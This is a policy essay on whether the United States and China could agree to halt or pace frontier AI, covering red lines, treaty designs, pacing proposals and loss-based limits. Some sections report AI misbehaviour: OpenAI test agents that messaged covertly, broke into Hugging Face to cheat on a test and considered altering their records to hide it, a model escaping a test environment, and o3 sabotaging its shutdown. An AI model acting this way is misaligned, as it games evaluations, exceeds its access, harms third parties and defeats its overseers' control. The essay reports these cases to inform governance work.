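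The two presidents have exchanged promises on only one danger, nuclear command. An opinion article in Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, went further and urged both countries to prohibit integrating nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. But this fear is about where armed forces install AI, so it gives neither side a reason to stop training better models.

Fear of AI also does not lead governments directly to a halt. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials who hold this view will try standards, tests and emergency plans before a halt.

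### What experts from both countries agree on

Scientists have produced a more specific list. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to

1. copy or improve itself without human approval;
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power;
3. substantially help anyone to build weapons of mass destruction;
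4. carry out seriously harmful cyber attacks by itself;
5. mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

Their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on non-state attackers. Participants warned that within a year, groups with limited skills might be able to use some of the cyber-attack methods of a state, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The founders of the series include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They are respected in both countries but do not make policy in either. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, many of China's academic debates on AI governance have had little influence on its policy.

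Former officials have played a larger part in the talks between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. These unofficial talks on AI and national security began in October 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. They discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, introduced the group's work at a public event in January 2025 (Brookings (2025)).

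People with this background know what a defence ministry will tolerate, and they have not tried to ban military AI. A Brookings road map calls giving up military AI "unachievable" and suggests common expectations for testing instead. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposed an order in which the two countries might govern military uses, and her Chinese counterpart Xiao Qian praised the effort but doubted that genuine dialogue was easy under strategic rivalry (Xiao, 2025).

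In February 2026 the Brookings and Tsinghua group turned to AI misuse by terrorists and criminals. The Tsinghua centre's March 2026 report treats this as a serious risk to international security, but one chapter covers differing perceptions of the danger. The group's choice of subject is mild evidence that former officials find it easier to discuss private attackers than each other's armies.

Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so their paper carries some weight with the US government, but it is not policy. They saw commercial competition, disagreement over the role of the United Nations, and different values as obstacles to joint work. They suggested official talks on military AI, a leaders' summit that included AI, and more technical experts in unofficial talks. If rivalry made all of that impossible, they wrote, the United States could work with Britain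 and Japan. The leaders' summits have since taken place. None of the options would limit training.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask what two rivals could work on together without regretting it. They judge each area of research by four risks:

1. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
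2. It might help the rival more than oneself.
3. It might expose other national secrets.
4. It might let the rival do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

| Area | Example | A main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Exposing details of chips and data centres | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side bending the rules in its favour | Easier |
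| Infrastructure | Shared computing power for safety research | Use of the same chips to build better models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's knowledge of weapons | Exposing what each side knows about weapons | Harder |

The two easier areas mostly involve confirming or writing down what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent for sharing more. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental launch would have threatened both countries.

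These results complicate the use of a capability trigger. The two governments could work together on proving that training had stopped and on defining the event that should stop it, but cooperating on the test for the dangerous ability would be harder. Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese team might well worry more about foreign inspectors in data centres.

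### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 both governments saw a small but real loss of control. OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into attacks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on the hard tasks left notes for one another on an internal server not meant for messages, then used the server to reach the internet and look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

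Around 11 July some of the agents used leaked login credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on a test, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed frontier training runs, so for a short time it voluntarily did what a halt would have required.

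American politicians drew opposite lessons from the attack. Hugging Face had investigated it with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on leading American models got in the way. In a post the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, took this as a reason to limit American models less (Fortune (2026)). After the admission, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent safety testing (Carrier Management (2026)). The administration had already restricted some models in June over hacking fears, so not every restriction that summer was a response to the incident.

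The break-in did not persuade the administration to slow down. Treasury Secretary Bessent did not deny the danger when he said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as the Center for American Progress reports.

In China, the science ministry's newspaper covered the break-in soberly, while official social media accounts spread the news that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that a Chinese model had come to the rescue. ChinaTalk, which collected these reactions, found little sign that Beijing considered the threat urgent. The Chinese model, GLM-5.2, seems to have played a less dramatic part than the headlines suggested, helping mostly with the investigation afterwards. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, emphasises how closely the two countries' AI industries are connected: an American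 model attacked an American company, which turned to a Chinese model for help.

Version 3.0 of China's framework, issued on 14 September, added a box about models that break out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The box does not name OpenAI, but its description matches the OpenAI incident. Other Chinese measures cannot be responses to the incident, because China had issued its guidelines on agents in May, and its planned mandatory standard appeared within a week of OpenAI's admission, too soon to have started with it. The United Nations' scientific panel, which covers non-military AI, reviewed the incident in its first thematic brief, according to a Chinese report carried by Sina.

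A visible failure gave American and Chinese officials a shared example, but neither government offered to slow down. Fear of AI also remained largely tied to fear of the rival country. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an industry analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), thought Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

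### Surveys and policy games

In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford's AI Index reports that 83% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products and services, and people who agreed may still fear an AI that nobody can switch off.

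In April 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing surveyed 566 people about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. About 27% supported the pause, but more than 90% wanted every large model to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. If that still holds, Chinese leaders would face little public resistance to safety rules, but also little demand for a halt. The survey was small, and models have improved a great deal since.

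Answers about catastrophe depend heavily on wording, so negotiators should not read much into the exact figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%, although the outcome should be less likely from one cause than from all causes combined.

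Policy games show how people behave under artificial pressure. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games and found that races destabilised the imagined world and that avoiding catastrophe depended on cooperation. Their findings rest on the impressions of the people who ran the games. Neither the games nor the surveys measure the beliefs of the few officials who would decide on a halt.

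### Dangers without a friendly user

Many people see loss of control as the best trigger for a halt. Governments may want to keep other capabilities for users they favor, such as their own air forces, but nobody wants an AI system that ignores its operators, and no ministry would argue for keeping one.

A spy service could use most of the OpenAI agents' skills, even concealment. According to ChinaTalk, METR's investigation found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering their own records to hide what they had done. A trigger would therefore have to depend on disobedience rather than skill, and it would take effect only after something had gone wrong and someone had noticed.

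A halt whose trigger has no friendly user still deprives armed forces of the better tools that new models would have brought. But the choice of trigger helps by giving governments a reason to want the halt when the trigger occurs. After a serious loss of control, a government has reason to think that its own next model would be dangerous to it. Misuse by terrorists gives it much less reason to think so, because it can keep the next model locked up and go on training.

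Some governments may think that only their rival will lose control. In August 2026 the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian blamed an "American disease" for the outlook of American AI companies, and Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this could still sign a halt and then violate it. Suppose it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, and puts the chance that its rival causes one at 10% and the chance that it causes one itself at 1%. A mutual halt removes an expected loss of about 11, while racing is worth only 5 to the government, so it signs. Once the rival has stopped, cheating carries an expected loss of only 1, so the government cheats if cheating is also worth 5.

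Compliance therefore depends on each government's fear of its own models, and evidence of the rival's failures does not increase that fear. Chinese officials had evidence of a Chinese model's failure in August, when Kimi K3 got round the barriers of a British test environment, The Straits Times reports. The framework's drafters also describe breakouts as a general problem of advanced models, which is a better basis for an agreement than blaming American companies. An exchange of incident reports would help most if each side had to report its own failures.

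Biological weapons raise a different objection, because defensive research has military value. A laboratory that wants to recognise an engineered germ or prepare a vaccine against it can use a model trained on how such germs are made. A government can therefore want this knowledge for defence while wanting to keep it from terrorists. Version 2.0 of China's framework tells developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, which could make a model less useful to that laboratory.

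The two governments could still agree on a narrower test, which measures how much a model helps people without training. Teams of novices could try to grow a harmless microbe, some with the model's help and some without, so neither government would have to reveal what it knows about real weapons. If companies then had to withhold from the public any model that helped the novices substantially, military scientists would lose little. China would find this harder to accept than the United States, because its companies publish so many of their models.

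## Proposed bargains: how designers try to win both powers over

Anyone drafting an agreement between the United States and China has to guess what each would refuse. The drafts are therefore some evidence of what well-informed people think the two governments could accept, although most of the drafters work for safety groups or AI companies and none can negotiate for a government. The drafters disagree most about whether the United States should give up its lead in AI, protect it, or use it to force a deal.

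### Stopping everyone at once

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would cap training at 10^24 operations from the start, rather than after a dangerous capability appears, because they think nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research on more efficient training. The computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year on average, but progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A government that secretly made another discovery of that size could use 1.4 × 10^23 operations to train a model as capable as one that would otherwise require 10^24, the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spying,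 which they consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research.

The designers admit that their agreement gives up the American lead. It would end a race in which China is behind and give China an equal say in running the agreement, though an early freeze would leave the United States with the best existing models.

The agreement's weak point is breakout, because it leaves the chips intact. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using AI, and they accept that a country that cheated could move quickly. They propose close monitoring, then sanctions, and, if those fail, action to disrupt the forbidden project. They also want every other country included. They estimate that an American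 pause on its own would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two powers alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

Since neither government is ready to sign, Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This is in tension with their own argument against waiting, that every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes secret government data centres more likely. Stages make the first commitment easier to sign, but the last stage would still require armed forces to accept the full restrictions, perhaps later, when they have more to lose.

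### A tie that both sides enforce

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has no formal trigger either. Alarmed by a series of advances, an American president proposes joint control of AI, and China accepts. *Introducing Plan A* gives two reasons why China would accept: its leaders share some of the American fears, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

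Under one proposed bargain, the United States and China would keep raising a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts until researchers know how to make more capable systems safe. China would let American auditors into its data centres, and in exchange the United States would give up its lead and allow China time to catch up.

Raising the ceiling over time also protects against breakout, because a hidden programme would have to overtake the improving models that everyone may legally use. Plan A still aims to keep the deal short, since better chips and methods would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few scattered computers. Equal models alone would not keep the two countries equally strong, so the plan also covers economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year with AI's help and China's by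 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to zones that all parties monitor.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the planners have confused a shared interest with a bargain. Both governments may fear an uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who leads afterwards. Plan A appeals to Beijing because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Inspection cannot help if no division of the gains is acceptable to both governments.

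The planners reply, in effect, that leaders who understood the danger would care less about the lead. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics and points out that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control.

Fear of a catastrophe widens the range of deals that both sides would accept, but the fear may have to be strong. Suppose the American lead is worth 20 to Washington and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. Washington would give up the whole lead only if the deal made a catastrophe at least 20 percentage points less likely. It would give up half the lead for a 10-point reduction. A partial concession therefore needs less agreement about the danger. This favours the gradual approach that Friedman recommends, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

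Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that they see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be a little over 6% a year, and a five-year agreement would have about a 72% chance of surviving intact.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow frontier AI development and keep the United States ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments then try to bring in China. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

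Two months later, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He would talk to China about safety while keeping export controls on chips. China would gain a somewhat more careful rival, but not better chips or a chance to catch up. Amodei seems to expect little from Beijing, since most of his plan would work without China's cooperation.

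The proposal adds a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

Armed forces would lose very little, because the rule covers only AI research. The NSA could use a new model against foreign networks on the day it was finished. A breach would be hard to detect from outside, because researchers who break the rule are using a finished model on their own company's computers. That is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic, or American ones inside DeepSeek, would be much harder to arrange.

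The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how quickly AI might automate its own research. Lifland used it to estimate how much delay a waiting period would cause, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
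|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two delays are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. Lifland's figures are medians from a very wide range of outcomes. He also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Gould and Bostock say the effect is so modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Delaying the training run itself does even less. Lifland estimates that putting off a run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this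 delay.

If the relation between the wait and the delay to superintelligence at 14 to 60 days roughly held for longer waits, it would take a wait of about six months to gain the first of Amodei's extra years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day pledge to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near a cliff.

These delays are also large enough to matter in a race. If American companies alone waited 60 days, and China's progress did not depend on theirs, the resulting four-month delay would use up more than half of a seven-month lead. Lifland concludes that the United States cannot make the risk very small by itself. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for an international deal. If that failed, he would have the United States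 resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, comes closest to proposing a halt with a trigger. Its version of pacing would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading the use of existing models. Armed forces might even gain from this, because more computing power would be available to run the models they already have. IFP would also tighten chip controls to give the United States more time and more leverage over China.

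### Using the lead to force a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

China would leave the race in exchange for relief from US chip controls, and the United States would give up the chance to use those controls to secure a permanent lead. Amodei would keep export controls in place during talks, so his view of what the controls are for differs from the one behind this bargain.

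Fearon's model of bargaining suggests how the threat could help. With a yearly loss of 0.5 on each side, the average wait was ten years. If throttling raised China's loss to 2.5, the wait would fall to about three years and four months. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a threat can speed up talks even without changing anyone's view of the danger.

The threat will work only if Beijing believes that the United States would stop throttling once China agreed, and so far it has little reason to. Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes the task as not squandering the American advantage, and the administration tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen summit without offering to relax them in return for a slowdown. A country that expects to be throttled anyway should build its own chips as fast as it can. The threat also makes refusing more harmful to China without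 reducing what its armed forces would lose by signing.

### A limit on prediction instead of a named weapon

In November and December 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a limit that mentions no weapon at all. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

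loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He expects new and unpredictable capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (passage reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does.

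This measure has some advantages for a treaty. Inspectors would learn how good a country's general model is, but not which networks it can enter or how it would plan a war. Military leaders would not have to agree that their best new tool was too dangerous to own. The measure also reflects gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute for that reason. A fixed limit would also stop the leader first and let the laggard catch up to the same level, which is close to what Plan A offers China.

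The limit would have to be ready soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new pace, a company would cross Pachocki's window in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old pace.

A bigger difficulty is that pretraining is only the first stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. If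 those scores are on Epoch AI's index, the gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

So an intelligence service could stay within the pre-training limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model a much better hacker. That would make the limit easier for the service to accept, but less effective at preventing dangerous AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

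Larsen and colleagues also worry about breakout. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods at the frontier. A country that left the agreement could apply them all at once and return close to the old trend, and a spy could steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because it gains time and governments might lift it gradually, but they would add restrictions on pretraining research.

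Developers could also cheat on the loss figure itself. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never uses the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Even honest figures are hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim notes. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70 per token, and another's splits it into 1,700 with an average loss of 0.60. The second looks better per token, but its total loss is 1,020 against the first's 910, so it predicts the passage less well. Comparing total loss on the same passage would fix that. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test set, though in a treaty both governments would have to trust that nobody had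 leaked it.

### How to leave

A government may sign more readily if it knows how to get out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares eight treaties, including the Washington naval treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and finds that none specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. Most of their exit terms deal with a country that wants to leave early.

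Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke's four-month notice period is meant for the case where a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the building began would be free in time to stay ahead. A longer notice period would leave it bound while the outsider caught up.

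But a member also fears being caught unprepared when another member leaves, so it wants long notice. An escalator clause like the one in the London naval treaty would ease the conflict between these two fears, because members could respond to an outsider without leaving and still keep a long notice period for withdrawal. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

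A fixed term also has a drawback. Finke expects companies to spend the agreement's last months preparing to race if they think it will lapse, and a defence ministry could do the same.

### The case for signing nothing

Some American critics would reject all these designs. Before the Beijing summit, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advised the administration to talk but sign nothing binding. It warned that a rival can leave openly, as Japan left the Washington naval treaty, or cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. In both cases the country that kept its word ended up worse off, and R Street sees nothing in AI that can be counted the way naval tonnage was.

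However, neither of those treaties had inspectors, whereas the 1987 missile treaty did and lasted three decades. Training compute can also be measured, somewhat as warship tonnage could, at least while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. R Street's argument would be stronger if new methods needed far fewer of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat and also argue that slowing the leader helps a country that is behind. They say inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They argue that the United States should instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent, and develop AI as fast as it can.

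A limit on all large training runs avoids part of this objection. Uneven compliance is a more serious problem, but Plan A starts from the same assumption, that each side will cheat as much as it can, and asks whether the deal would still be worth having. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on knowing where the chips are. They describe servers that smugglers allegedly sent through Singapore under false papers, and Chinese buyers who rent banned chips over the internet. They could answer that denial is useful even if some chips get through and does not need China's consent, whereas a halt needs a nearly complete count of chips.

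Building AI faster does not reduce the danger that its developers will lose control of it. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when told to allow it. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important, but keeping a model away from China does not ensure that its American owners can control it.

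### Lower costs and later costs

Some features of these designs reduce what armed forces give up. The most useful is the freedom to use any finished model, which Amodei and IFP preserve and Scher and colleagues largely allow for existing models. Basing the limit on a general measure such as compute or loss means that inspections reveal less, although the limit may be just as strict. A common ceiling reduces the military loss for each side, because neither has to fear that the other's legal models will pull ahead. But it also erodes the American lead, so it may lose more votes in Washington than it wins.

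Stages and short terms mostly change when a government has to give up a military advantage. They still help because a government can learn in the early stages whether its rival complies, and Friedman's reversible steps depend on that. But if the forbidden capability becomes more valuable every year, the defence ministry that accepted the first stage will have a stronger case against the next. A drafter can partly prevent this by putting the inspections and the limit on new chips into the first stage, before any ministry has a programme that depends on breaking them.
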